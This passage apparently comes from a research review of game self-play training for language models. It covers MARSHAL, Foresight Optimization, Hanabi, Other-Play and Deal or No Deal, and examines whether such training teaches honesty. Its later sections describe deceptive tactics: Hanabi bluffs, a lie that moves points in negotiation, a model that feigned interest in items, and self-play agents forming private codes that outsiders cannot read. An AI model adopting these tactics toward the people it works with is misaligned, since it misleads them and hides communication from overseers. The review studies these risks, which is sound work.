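| Mini Hanabi specialist | 62.05 | 73.70 | 81.54 |
| Generalist | 62.79 | 75.96 | 82.15 |

Scores can be compared reliably only within a column, because the solo tests used different evaluation software from the team tests. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the untrained model scored 39.8% alone and 80.7% in debate. A gap that large probably comes more from differences in how the software prompts the model and reads its answers than from debate.

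AQUA also accounts for most of the improvement in some solo averages. The generalist gained 12.2 points on it, but its average over the other six tests rose by 0.4. On those six, training on Hanabi or poker made little difference to a model working alone. The Hanabi specialist gained 0.2 and the poker specialist lost 0.7, while the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist gained 2.2.

On GPQA, every game-trained model answering alone scored below the untrained model's 39.4%. The Tic-Tac-Toe specialist scored 38.9%, SPIRAL 37.4%, the Hanabi specialist 36.4%, the generalist 34.8% and the poker specialist 33.8%, which is 11 fewer correct answers than the untrained model. Scores on the MMLU questions rose slightly, so the models did not get worse at science in general, but there is no sign here that cooperative training protects against the GPQA loss. The paper's abstract reports a 7.6-point gain on GPQA, which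 comes from the debate system, where the generalist scored 45.5% and the untrained model 37.9%.

The paper and its appendix give no error bars and report no repeated training runs with different random seeds, so a difference between two specialists could come from the games or from chance in a single run.

### Matching the game to the team

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for AutoGen. The debate scores support the first claim, since both competitive specialists beat the Hanabi specialist, by 1.3 and 0.8 points. The AutoGen scores only partly support the second. The Hanabi specialist beat the Tic-Tac-Toe specialist by 1.4 points but tied with the poker specialist at 81.54, although poker is purely competitive.

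The Hanabi specialist's gain in AutoGen also comes from very few problems. The specialist solved three more problems than the untrained model on the 30-problem AIME and three more on the 40-problem AMC. Its average over the other five tests fell by 0.1 points, while the poker specialist's rose by 1.0.

In a more direct test, described in the appendix, Yuan and colleagues used the same method to train a model on the two competitive games without Hanabi. This model scored 75.24 in debate and 80.34 in AutoGen, compared with 75.96 and 82.15 for the generalist. They say the larger gap in AutoGen confirms that cooperative games are necessary for cooperative tasks. But the poker specialist had scored 81.54 in AutoGen without any cooperative training. If leaving out Hanabi lowered the AutoGen score by 1.8 points, then by the same reasoning adding Tic-Tac-Toe to poker lowered it by 1.2, which would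 be surprising.

The same model scored 24% of the maximum in Mini Hanabi, below the untrained model's 30%. Yuan and colleagues explain that a model trained only on competitive games naturally fails to learn cooperation. But the Tic-Tac-Toe and poker specialists, each also trained only on a competitive game, scored 50% and 45%. Either training on both games together interferes with learning cooperation, or results vary a lot between runs. Repeated runs would be needed to tell which.

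There is also reason to doubt the theory itself, because both systems are teams with a shared goal. Debaters argue against each other, but the benchmark counts only whether their final answer is right.

The case for mixing game types is somewhat stronger. The 4B generalist had the highest average in both team systems. A larger generalist, trained from Qwen3-8B, improved on its starting model by 2.6 points in debate and 3.9 in AutoGen. But there were no 8B specialists to compare it with, and the 4B generalist had three times as much training as the 4B specialists.

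Yuan and colleagues also trained a model on all three games with SPIRAL's rule for calculating advantages. It scored 25% in Mini Hanabi, compared with 54% for the generalist, and its team averages were also lower, at 74.23 and 80.39. A developer who adds Hanabi to a SPIRAL-style set-up without changing this rule may therefore learn little about the value of cooperative training, because the model may never learn the game.

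### New games and fixed opponents

Each training game has a harder related game that the models did not practise: Connect Four for Tic-Tac-Toe, Leduc Hold'em for Kuhn poker, and Simple Hanabi, which has more cards and colours, for Mini Hanabi. The generalist reached 37% of the maximum score in Simple Hanabi, compared with 14% for the untrained model. In Leduc Hold'em, Yuan and colleagues report an improvement of 28.7%. The raw results in the appendix suggest that this is the lead over SPIRAL, and that the lead over the untrained model is about 16 points. The average loss per hand against a near-optimal opponent fell from 0.66 to 0.49 chips.

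Training on a competitive game also improved cooperative play. The Tic-Tac-Toe specialist averaged 2.02 points out of 4 in Mini Hanabi, compared with 1.20 for the untrained model and 2.22 for the Hanabi specialist. Tic-Tac-Toe training therefore produced about 80% of the gain that came from training on Hanabi.

Part of this gain may come from shorter answers. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Tic-Tac-Toe specialist without the bonus for short answers, its Mini Hanabi score fell from 50% to 38%, and the share of games it lost by writing too much rose from 10% to 20%. A model that avoids these losses will look more cooperative even if it understands its partner no better.

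The poker specialist's improvement at poker is hard to distinguish from chance. Against an optimal opponent, it lost 0.107 chips per hand as opener and 0.103 as responder, while the untrained model lost 0.148 and 0.141. A perfect player would lose 0.056 as opener and win 0.056 as responder. The model wins or loses at least one chip per hand, so an average over 1,000 hands has a random error of at least 0.03, and the improvement in each seat is only about 0.04. These scores also don't measure how often the model bluffs, because a responder with the Jack does equally well against an optimal opponent by bluffing or checking.

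Yuan and colleagues then replaced self-play with fixed expert opponents. A model trained on Tic-Tac-Toe against a search program was better than the self-play specialist at beating that program, but worse at Connect Four and both versions of Hanabi. A model trained on Kuhn poker against the optimal strategy lost every game of Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect Four and scored nothing in Hanabi. These results suggest that the model could no longer produce valid moves in other games, rather than that it chose poor ones.

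Yuan and colleagues conclude that self-play is essential for general skill. That holds for the games, but the benchmark scores in the appendix show that skill at new games and skill at mathematics do not always improve together. The Tic-Tac-Toe model trained against the fixed opponent averaged 65.9% on the seven tests when working alone, more than any self-play model. Its debate and AutoGen scores appear to be swapped, since each set matches the usual level of the other system. If so, it equalled the self-play specialist in debate at 75.0% and trailed it by 1.7 points in AutoGen at 78.5%.

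### Failures between agents

Yuan and colleagues classified the generalist's failures on GPQA to see why it did better in debate. One category, "inter-agent misalignment", covers breakdowns in teamwork, such as ignoring another agent's message or drifting away from the task, and doesn't refer to a model's goals or values. These teamwork failures fell by 11.5%, while failures of system design, such as formatting errors and repetition, fell by about 7%.

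The improvement in teamwork is encouraging, but the analysis compares only the generalist with the untrained model. The gain could therefore have come from Hanabi, poker, Tic-Tac-Toe or the extra practice.

Yuan and colleagues also print examples of reasoning that they think carried over from the games. In Hanabi, the model considers whether a partner's hint means that it should play a card. In AutoGen, it infers that its partner may be unsure because the partner gave an answer without the marker that ends the conversation. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the specialist reasons that it should defend because it moves second. In debate, it reasons that it should look for an alternative answer and "convince the judge" because it is on the negative side.

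In the debate example, the system requires the model to argue an assigned side, and the judge knows this, so the model is not lying to a partner. But a model that has learned to argue for its side might do so even when it believes the other side is right. Yuan and colleagues did not check for this, and they report no test of honesty in the main text or the appendix.

The training games give the models no chance to lie. On each turn, the model picks from a list of legal moves, and the other player never sees its private reasoning. Even hints in Hanabi are always true, because the model chooses a colour or number and the program reveals the matching cards. MARSHAL therefore shows that training on games without false messages can improve performance in team settings, but it gives no evidence on whether cooperative training makes a model more honest when it can speak freely.

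### Two language games in Foresight Optimization

*Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) also compares a cooperative game with a competitive one, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. In its experiments, players do speak freely.

The cooperative game, Cooperative RSA, takes its name from the rational speech act framework, a theory of how listeners infer what speakers mean. Both players see a list of objects, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The speaker names one feature per turn, and the listener narrows down the list. Suppose the speaker says "circle" and three objects are circles, only one of them rough. A listener who expects the speaker to be helpful can rule out the rough circle, because "rough" would have been a better clue to it.

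Both players receive the same reward, which depends on how many turns they take. If T is the number of turns used, m the fewest that rational players would need and n the number of relevant features, a successful game that takes longer than m turns pays approximately

((n − T)/(n − m))²

With n = 4 and m = 2, finishing in two turns earns a reward of 1, three turns earns 0.25 and four turns earns almost nothing. A game that ends after T turns, where T is less than m, earns (T/m)², so a lucky guess after one turn also gets only 0.25. A false clue would usually lower the speaker's own score.

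The competitive game is Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it by accident, while the defender tries to guess it first. The winner gets +1 and the loser −1. In one published example, the secret word is "appetency", and the attacker chats about restaurants and buffets before asking for the term for a desire for food. The attacker hides the purpose of its questions, but the defender knows it faces an opponent, so this is closer to bluffing than to lying to a partner.

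The models first imitated dialogues that larger models had written, then learned from recorded games against themselves. Standard training improves each player's behaviour as if the other player would stay the same. Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO) adds a correction for how the other player will learn in response:

update for player 1 = ∇₁O₁ + η (∇₂O₁)(∇₁∇₂O₂)

O₁ and O₂ measure how well each player is doing, and the subscript on ∇ shows whose behaviour is changing. The first term is the standard gradient, and the second is a correction with weight η = 0.1. In the correction, ∇₁∇₂O₂ describes how player 1's behaviour would change what player 2 learns next, and ∇₂O₁ describes how that would affect player 1. The correction should push a player to help its partner learn in a cooperative game, but in a competitive game it rewards steering the opponent towards worse play. Training with it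 takes 3 to 3.5 times as long as with the standard method.

Wang, Duan and colleagues tested transfer to other games, not to mathematics or science. They used seven of the eight games in the benchmark from *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the average score and the score in one game, the Diner's Dilemma.

| FoPO training | Llama average | Llama Diner | Qwen average | Qwen Diner |
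|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 69.6 | 57.7 | 13.1 |
| Cooperative RSA | 59.3 | 89.1 | 62.0 | 20.3 |
| Adversarial Taboo | 59.1 | 95.2 | 61.7 | 26.9 |
| Both | 60.1 | 98.4 | 64.3 | 32.7 |

The averages in the first row are calculated from the seven individual game scores. The paper reports an average of 51.49 for the untrained Qwen model, but that figure does not match the game scores it lists, and using it would more than double the apparent gain.

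The two kinds of training gave almost the same average, with the cooperative game ahead by 0.2 points for Llama and 0.3 for Qwen. These gaps are far too small to matter, since one model's overall score ranged from 62.3 to 69.5 across five runs in Huang and colleagues' own tests. But the cooperative game used less data, with 15,000 dialogues for imitation and 3,000 game set-ups for reinforcement learning, compared with 32,000 and 9,000 for Taboo. Imitation alone raised Llama's average to about 56.5 with either game, so most of its gain did not come from self-play.

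The Diner's Dilemma shows a possible difference between the games. Ten diners split the bill equally. A cheap dish costs 10 and is worth 15 to the person who eats it, while an expensive one costs 20 and is worth 20. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out 5 ahead. If one diner switches to the expensive dish, everyone's share of the bill rises from 10 to 11, so that diner comes out 9 ahead and the others 4. If everyone switches, they all break even. Huang and colleagues class this as a "betraying game" and treat the expensive dish as the correct choice, so a higher score means more exploitation of the group.

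Models trained with FoPO on Taboo chose the expensive dish in the Diner's Dilemma 6 to 7 points more often than those trained on the cooperative game. Without the Diner's Dilemma, the cooperative game's lead in the average grows to 1.2 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. The difference in dish choice is suggestive, but it reverses for Qwen under the standard training method, where the cooperative game gives 27.0 and Taboo 22.5. Cooperative training also raised the Diner score above the untrained model's in both cases.

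A model can score higher on the Diner game without becoming more selfish. GPT-3.5's score rose by 78.5 points when Huang and colleagues asked it to think step by step, presumably because it worked out the incentives. The diners send no messages, so the game measures willingness to exploit others but not to lie to them. Wang, Duan and colleagues report no test of honesty either.

The clearest difference Wang, Duan and colleagues found between the two games was that GRPO worked on Taboo but collapsed on the cooperative game, where the model ended up repeating the same token. They suspect the graded reward, because a pair that finds the target slowly can score below the group's average, and training then penalises it even though it succeeded. The collapse also occurred without dividing by the spread of the group's scores, so that step was not the cause. MARSHAL trained successfully on Hanabi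 with a modified GRPO, so the problem can be avoided, but a developer who switches from competitive to cooperative games may need to change the training rule as well.

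## Hanabi and training on one shared score

Yuan and colleagues used an eight-card version of Hanabi for training. The full game has 50 cards, and researchers have used it since 2019 as a standard test of whether programs can cooperate. Their work shows some benefits of cooperative training and a hazard that competitive games don't have.

### One turn of the game

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) sets out the rules. Each of the five colours has ten cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. The team builds one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it adds, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards but their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and a discard brings one back. If a player plays a card that isn't next in its colour's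 stack, the team loses one of its three lives. A team that loses all three scores zero.

Suppose only the red 1 is on the table. Alice sees that Bob holds a red 2, a blue 4, a green 2, a white 3 and a blue 5, so the red 2 is the only card he can play. She can name a colour or a number, and must then point out every card in his hand that matches. If she names 2, Bob learns that he has two 2s, but not which one he can play. If she names red, he learns that one card is red, but not its number. Still, Alice used a token to point out that card, most likely because he can play it, so he plays it and the team scores a point.

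Bob would need both hints to be certain. A team can't give two hints for every card, because it has 25 cards to play and, by Bard and colleagues' count, two players can give at most 29 hints in a game. Good players therefore rely on what a hint implies as well as on what it shows.

### True hints and false beliefs

As in Mini Hanabi, the rules require every hint to be literally true. Alice cannot call the blue 4 red, point out one 2 without the other, or name yellow when Bob has no yellow card. The shared score would give her no motive to lie anyway, but the rules also prevent a model training on Hanabi from trying it. Reinforcement learning can favour honesty over lying only if the model sometimes tries both and honesty scores better, so Hanabi can only teach a model which true hint to give. Cooperative RSA, the clue game described earlier, comes closer to training honesty because a speaker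 can give a false clue and usually loses points for it.

A true hint can also mislead. Bard and colleagues describe a popular move called the finesse. Suppose the white 1 is on the table, no red card is, and Cathy holds a red 2. Alice tells Cathy that the card is a 2. Cathy will wrongly conclude that it is the white 2, which could be played next. But Bob plays before Cathy and can anticipate her mistake. He reasons that Alice must have expected him to prevent it, so he must hold the red 1, probably as his newest card. He plays it, Cathy can then play her red 2, and the team has played two cards using one token.

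The H-Group, a community of experienced Hanabi players, publishes a guide to its conventions. The guide's *Level 11* explains an advanced move called the bluff. In one example, all the 2s are on the table, and Alice gives Cathy a red hint that marks a red 4. Under the group's conventions, this hint means the card can be played now, which would make it the red 3. Bob can see that it is a 4, so he concludes that he must hold the red 3 and plays his newest card. It turns out to be a blue 3, which can also be played, as Alice knew. Cathy sees that Bob's card wasn't red, works out that hers is the red 4, and keeps it for later.

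H-Group restricts bluffs because they involve not telling the truth, according to its *Summary / Cheat Sheet*. A player may bluff only the next player, and the false belief must clear up on the very next turn. The group calls this a "fib", while a false belief that lasts longer is a "lie" and breaks the rules. In one of its examples, a forbidden bluff leads Bob to play a blue 2 that he takes for the red 2. The card is playable, so nothing looks badly wrong, but Cathy then concludes that she must hold the red 2. She plays her newest card, which is actually the only blue 5 in the game, and the team can no longer complete the blue stack.

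A bluff in Hanabi uses a true hint to mislead a partner who has every reason to rely on it, whereas a poker bluff misleads an opponent. The shared score rewards such bluffs whenever they help the team. Human players have at least agreed to the convention beforehand, and Bob gains as much as Alice does, so this is very different from betrayal. But a developer who wants a model never to mislead its users, even for their own good, can't expect a shared score to teach that.

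### Training on rated moves

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi with two to five players. The best were 2025 models such as o3 and Grok-3-mini, which averaged about 15 to 18 points, while experienced human players score roughly 18 to 23.

The researchers then used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Instead of self-play, they used about 6,000 samples from games that o3 had played. A language model had rated the possible moves from −1 to 1, and training rewarded the small model according to those ratings. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from a judge of cooperative play, and is only indirect evidence about learning from a shared score.

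Training raised the small model's average Hanabi score by 7.5 points, or 156%, to about 12 when the prompt included the game program's deductions about each card. When the model had to keep its own notes from turn to turn, its average rose by 6.6 points. That is a 388% increase, but only because the untrained model had scored less than 2. The 156% figure is based on 20 games, and a team that lost all its lives kept its points, which is more lenient than the published rules.

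Imitating recorded games by o3 and Grok-3-mini raised the score by only about 21%. Ratings may have worked better because they also show the model which moves to avoid.

The table gives the results on tasks other than Hanabi, in percent.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group Guessing Game, first 200 games | 61.0 | 73.0 |
| Group Guessing Game, second 200 games | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| EventQA, 64,000 tokens | 84.0 | 85.6 |
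| EventQA, 128,000 tokens | 62.6 | 66.8 |
| EventQA, 800,000 tokens | 37.2 | 43.6 |
| IFBench, average | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| AIME 2025, average of ten attempts | 48.7 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025, solved at least once in ten attempts | 73.3 | 73.3 |

In the Group Guessing Game, ten agents each propose a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is 10 too high and every agent lowers its guess by 10, the total drops by 100. To succeed, each agent has to allow for what the others will do. Over both sets of games, the improvement is about three and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the agents exchange no messages, so the result concerns coordination rather than honesty.

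EventQA consists of multiple-choice questions about events in long texts, and the model's gain was larger on longer texts. A keyword search selected passages for the model, so it improved at using those passages, not at reading 800,000 tokens at once. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the gain to practice in keeping notes on a changing game. That is plausible, though a long competitive game might teach the same skill.

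The AIME mathematics average rose by only the equivalent of four more correct answers in 300 attempts, and the number of problems the model solved at least once stayed at 22 out of 30. The Mini Hanabi specialist that Yuan and colleagues trained through self-play also improved little on most tests when it worked alone. However, both models could already reason well before training, and competitive games did little for such models in SPIRAL. These results suggest that Hanabi helps with coordination and keeping track of events, but they don't show that a competitive game would have done more for mathematics.

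Ramesh and colleagues propose training their model further through full Hanabi self-play. They cite open-source experiments by Marquez (2026), which suggest that such training can improve small models' cooperation.

They also call the ability to model other people's beliefs a "double-edged sword", because someone could use it for manipulation or social engineering. They respond that they train only for cooperative goals. The Hanabi bluff illustrates the risk, since Alice has to predict exactly which false conclusion Bob will draw and how he will act on it. A model that learns to do this to help a partner has learned most of what it would need to exploit one. None of the tests in the table measures whether models use the skill that way.

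### How self-play produces a private code

Even human teams can fail because they read hints differently. Board Game Arena, a website where people play Hanabi, advises teams to agree on conventions before a game. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) uses the philosopher David Lewis's definition of a convention as a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem when other patterns would have worked too. Driving on the left is one example.

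Copies of a model that share a score settle on conventions during training that an outsider has no way of knowing. Bard and colleagues found that one of their self-play agents used colour hints to mark a card its partner could discard, while another used them to show which card to play. In cross-play, where agents are tested with unfamiliar partners, agents that scored 20 or more with their own copies did far worse with agents from separate training runs, and some scored almost nothing.

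Optimal play in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees a minimum result even against an opponent that learned separately, but cooperative games offer no such guarantee with a partner that learned separately.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. A match scores 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the nine, but another pair will probably settle on a different one, so players from different pairs match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one that stands out. Ordinary self-play never finds this solution because it scores lower in training.

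Other-Play prevents agents from agreeing on arbitrary labels. During training, it shuffles the labels separately for each player, so that one player's red may be the other's blue. The shuffles are limited to those that leave the game itself unchanged. The agents then look for the strategy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the strategy, and φ is a random relabelling. In the lever game, a player who chooses a lever that pays 1 now matches a relabelled partner only one time in nine, even in training, while the 0.9 lever always matches.

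In Hanabi, ordinary self-play agents averaged 23.97 when playing with copies of themselves but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with separately trained agents. In one such pair, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read the hint as "play your second card". Other-Play, which shuffled the colours during training, raised the cross-play score to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable. The agents' scores with copies of themselves hardly changed.

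Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The same self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed only in their training seed, so good results between near-identical runs are weak evidence that people can follow a model's hints.

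Other-Play also leaves some private codes intact. Shuffling the colours can't stop two agents from using a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and one of the Other-Play agents used this code.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) separates what a hint shows from what players have come to mean by it. If Alice tells Bob that a card is green, he knows its colour. If the two habitually name a colour only when the card can be played, he also knows that he can play it. A person who doesn't know about this habit would learn only the colour.

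The first level of off-belief learning trains the agent to interpret every past move as if a random player had made it. A random player hints at green cards whether or not they can be played, so the hint conveys only the colour. The agent still assumes that both players will act sensibly from then on, so it learns to give useful facts. Interpreting hints this way should also rule out finesses and bluffs, because a partner who doesn't consider why a player gave a hint can't draw a false conclusion from it.

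At the second level, the agent interprets past moves as if a first-level player had made them, and each higher level builds on the one below in the same way. In theory, each level has only one solution, so separate training runs should arrive at the same conventions. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. The last column is for games with a program that imitates human players.

| Training method | With its own copy | With a separate run | With the human imitator |
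|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The ordinary self-play agents come from the 2020 experiment and use different networks, so that row is not strictly comparable. Still, giving up conventions altogether lowered the score by only about three points. Rebuilding them one level at a time recovered those points, and the agents could still interpret one another's moves. All of these agents learned Hanabi from scratch and had no human language, whereas language models have already learned what words ordinarily mean, and many have been trained on text about Hanabi.

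### Language models with unfamiliar partners

Ramesh and colleagues report that language models cope better with unfamiliar partners than self-play agents do. They tested two models that had to keep their own notes. Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini agent and the rest o4-mini scored between the two. In five-player games, the one Grok-3-mini agent added about 1.7 points. Two different self-play agents from the table would have scored far below either agent's usual level when paired. The researchers call this preliminary evidence because it comes from one pair of models.

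*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. One of its tests is a small game that the off-belief researchers had also used. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They win 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, but they have not agreed on what it means. She can also give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

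If Bob always guesses and reads the light as Alice intends with probability p, signalling earns 20p − 10 on average. This beats the guaranteed 5 from removing the wall only if p is above 3/4. With a stranger, p is nearer 1/2, so Alice should remove the wall.

Many models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that any meaning for the light was arbitrary, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5. Results were worse when a model was told that its partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, although it had no consistent code to share with itself.

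Greater ability doesn't reliably help. Qwen3-14B played the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues also tested models on a reduced version of Hanabi, where most failures came from mismatched conventions. In a typical failure, the player receiving a hint assumed that every marked card would eventually be worth playing, but the player giving the hint did not.

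The two studies are compatible because a Hanabi team can lose points to misunderstandings and still score between its members' usual levels, whereas a single misunderstanding decides the cat-and-dog game. But neither cross-play test used models that had trained on Hanabi through self-play, so they don't show whether such training would give language models a private code. Separate runs start with the same ordinary word meanings, but self-play could still lead them to different conventions, especially in a set-up like SPIRAL's, which doesn't penalize drifting from the original model.

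Hayler and colleagues found that it can help to give models a short written principle: avoid any signal that an equally good but different signal could replace. With this principle in their prompts, the models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. Across nine coordination tasks, the principle reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in tasks where partners had time to develop a convention as they played, it made the models too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option.

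## One negotiation game under three payoff rules

Hanabi and poker differ in their moves and in what players can tell each other, as well as in their scoring, so comparing models trained on them can't isolate the effect of the payoffs. Liao and colleagues avoided this problem by using one game, Deal or No Deal, and changing only the reward. The work dates from June 2024 and used GPT-3.5, then the most capable model the public could fine-tune, so its scores are outdated, but the design is still useful.

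### The rule and a worked example

Two players divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and the whole pool is worth 10 to each of them. They exchange messages freely, and then each privately submits a list of the items it will take. If the two lists add up exactly to the pool, the players score the value of their items. If not, both get nothing.

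Let X be the value of player 1's items to player 1, and Y the value of player 2's items to player 2. The rewards are

R1 = X + λY

R2 = Y + λX

With λ = 1, each player receives the sum of both scores, so the game is cooperative. With λ = 0, each receives only its own score, so the game is mixed-motive. With λ = −1, each receives its own score minus the other's, so the game is zero-sum.

Suppose the pool contains one book, two hats and three balls. Ann values the book at 6, each hat at 2 and the balls at nothing. Ben values each hat and each ball at 2 and the book at nothing. The book should go to Ann and the balls to Ben, which leaves only the hats to negotiate. The table lists Ann's reward first, then Ben's.

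| Outcome | λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the book and one hat, Ben the rest | 16, 16 | 8, 8 | 0, 0 |
| Ann gets the book and both hats, Ben the balls | 16, 16 | 10, 6 | +4, −4 |
| Ann gets everything | 10, 10 | 10, 0 | +10, −10 |
| No agreement | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The first case is λ = 0. If Ann admits that the balls are worthless to her, leaving them to Ben is no concession, and he can reasonably hold out for a hat. If she instead claims that each ball is worth 2 points to her and offers all three for both hats, Ben thinks she is giving up 6 points to gain 4, so he accepts. In fact she gives up nothing, and the lie moves 2 points from Ben to her.

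With λ = 1, the same lie gains Ann nothing, because a hat adds 2 to the shared score whoever gets it. A bigger lie would hurt them both. If she said each ball was worth 3 to her, Ben would sensibly give her the balls, and the shared score would fall from 16 to 10.

With λ = −1, the lie is worth 4 points to Ann if Ben believes it, but he has more reason to be suspicious. He should accept only if he expects to gain from the deal, so Ann would also have to hide the book's value.

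### Keeping the better half of the games

In each round of training, two copies of the model play 500 games, which gives 1,000 dialogues, two per game, one from each player's side. A program averages the scores and keeps the dialogues that scored above the average. Fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate those dialogues, and the new version plays the next 500 games. Liao and colleagues repeated this for up to ten rounds.

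This method, called filtered behaviour cloning, is cruder than the advantage-based training in SPIRAL. It discards bad games instead of making the behaviour in them less likely, and it gives a game that barely passes the filter the same weight as one with a perfect score.

As a result, the method encourages lying only slightly more than honesty. In the first round with λ = 0, the average score was 0.4, so any deal that earned a player at least one point passed the filter. Even at the final average of 5.8, the filter would keep both players' dialogues from the honest 8–8 deal and the dishonest 10–6 deal, and all of them would get equal weight.

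### What improved

The table compares the model before and after training. The two columns use different scales because the cooperative score includes both players' points. In self-play, the highest possible average is 7.5 with λ = 0 and 15 with λ = 1.

| Measure | Each for itself (λ = 0) | Cooperative (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with its own copy | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
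| Agreements with its own copy | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreements with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

The cooperative score with people peaked at 11.6 and fell before the tenth round. It started higher because people who shared a score with the untrained model helped it through its mistakes.

These are large gains, but Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of them to the model completing more games. The untrained model invented items, forgot its own values and broke the message format, which the trained model rarely did. They found that training did not appear to teach high-level strategy or negotiation tactics.

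The self-play scores support this for λ = 0. Dividing each score by its agreement rate shows that a completed deal was worth roughly 6 points both before and after training. In the cooperative game, the value of a deal rose from about 10 to 13 points, so the model probably did learn to divide the items better in that game, at least with its own copy. About 98% of its cooperative deals with the copy left no way to raise one player's item score without lowering the other's, compared with 59% of those with people.

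GPT-3.5 improved about as much without self-play when it was fine-tuned on 300 successful games between people. It then scored 5.3 playing with a copy of itself under λ = 0, compared with 5.8 after ten rounds of self-play. Fine-tuning on a similar number of GPT-4's cooperative games gave a score of 11.3.

Liao and colleagues did not test the models on mathematics, science or other general reasoning benchmarks, so their experiment does not show which payoff rule produces the best transfer to general reasoning.

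### Why the zero-sum version failed

With λ = −1, the average self-play score is zero however well the model plays, so the researchers tested the model from each round in 100 games against GPT-4. The model reached more agreements with a copy of itself as training went on, but it did not improve against GPT-4. About 95% of preliminary games with people ended without a deal.

The model had learned to list the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Suppose Ann and Ben settle on the 8–8 deal. If both make this mistake, Ann lists one hat and three balls, Ben lists the book and one hat, and the lists still add up to the pool. But if GPT-4 plays Ben, it correctly lists Ben's own items, one hat and three balls. The two lists then contain six balls and no book, so the deal fails. This is a private code like those of the Hanabi agents. It developed even though the score was purely competitive,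 because the players still had to coordinate their lists.

Zero-sum self-play succeeded a year later, when Liu and colleagues trained SPIRAL. Liao and colleagues attribute their own failure to a shortage of useful games. So few games ended in agreement that they loosened the filter to keep agreed deals with a score of zero. A model trained on so few examples can easily pick up a bad habit from them. SPIRAL also learns from losses, and its games produce a winner much more often.

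The game itself probably made matters worse. A player who folds in Kuhn poker loses the ante, but a player who refuses to agree in zero-sum Deal or No Deal stays level with the opponent. That result is as good as an even split and better than any deal that leaves the player behind. As in Simple Negotiation, players who know all the values will never both want an uneven deal, and rational opponents have no reason to believe each other.

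Wang and colleagues found that training stalled in Simple Negotiation, which fits this explanation because players there also draw if they run out of turns without settling. But no experiment has separated the effects of the algorithm, the scarcity of useful games and the option to refuse.

### Did the negotiators learn to lie?

Liao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to flag messages that misstated the player's values, proposed an impossible division or contradicted an agreement. The share of flagged messages fell from 27% to 6% with λ = 0 and from 24% to 4% in the cooperative game. The researchers conclude that sending mostly honest messages is a reasonable strategy even when players' interests partly conflict.

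That is encouraging, but the measure combines lies with plain errors. A model that stops inventing items will look more honest even if it has started to lie a little about its values. The payoff rule did affect how much the models said. Cooperative dialogues grew longer, and in them the models often shared their exact values. Dialogues with λ = 0 grew shorter and less varied.

Liao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work in which, they say, self-play increased the rate of lying. That work, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), introduced the game and makes a more limited claim. It reports "numerous cases" in which a model asked for an item it did not value and later "compromised" by giving it up, and says the agents "learnt to deceive" without anyone designing them to. It gives no rate of deception and no comparison with how often people did the same.

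In Lewis and colleagues' example, two hats are worth 5 points each to the model, and four books and one ball are worth nothing to it. The model first demands the hats and books. When the person refuses, it gives up the books and asks for only the hats, and ends with 10 points to the person's 6. The model never states a false value, so a checker that looks for false statements could easily miss this tactic.

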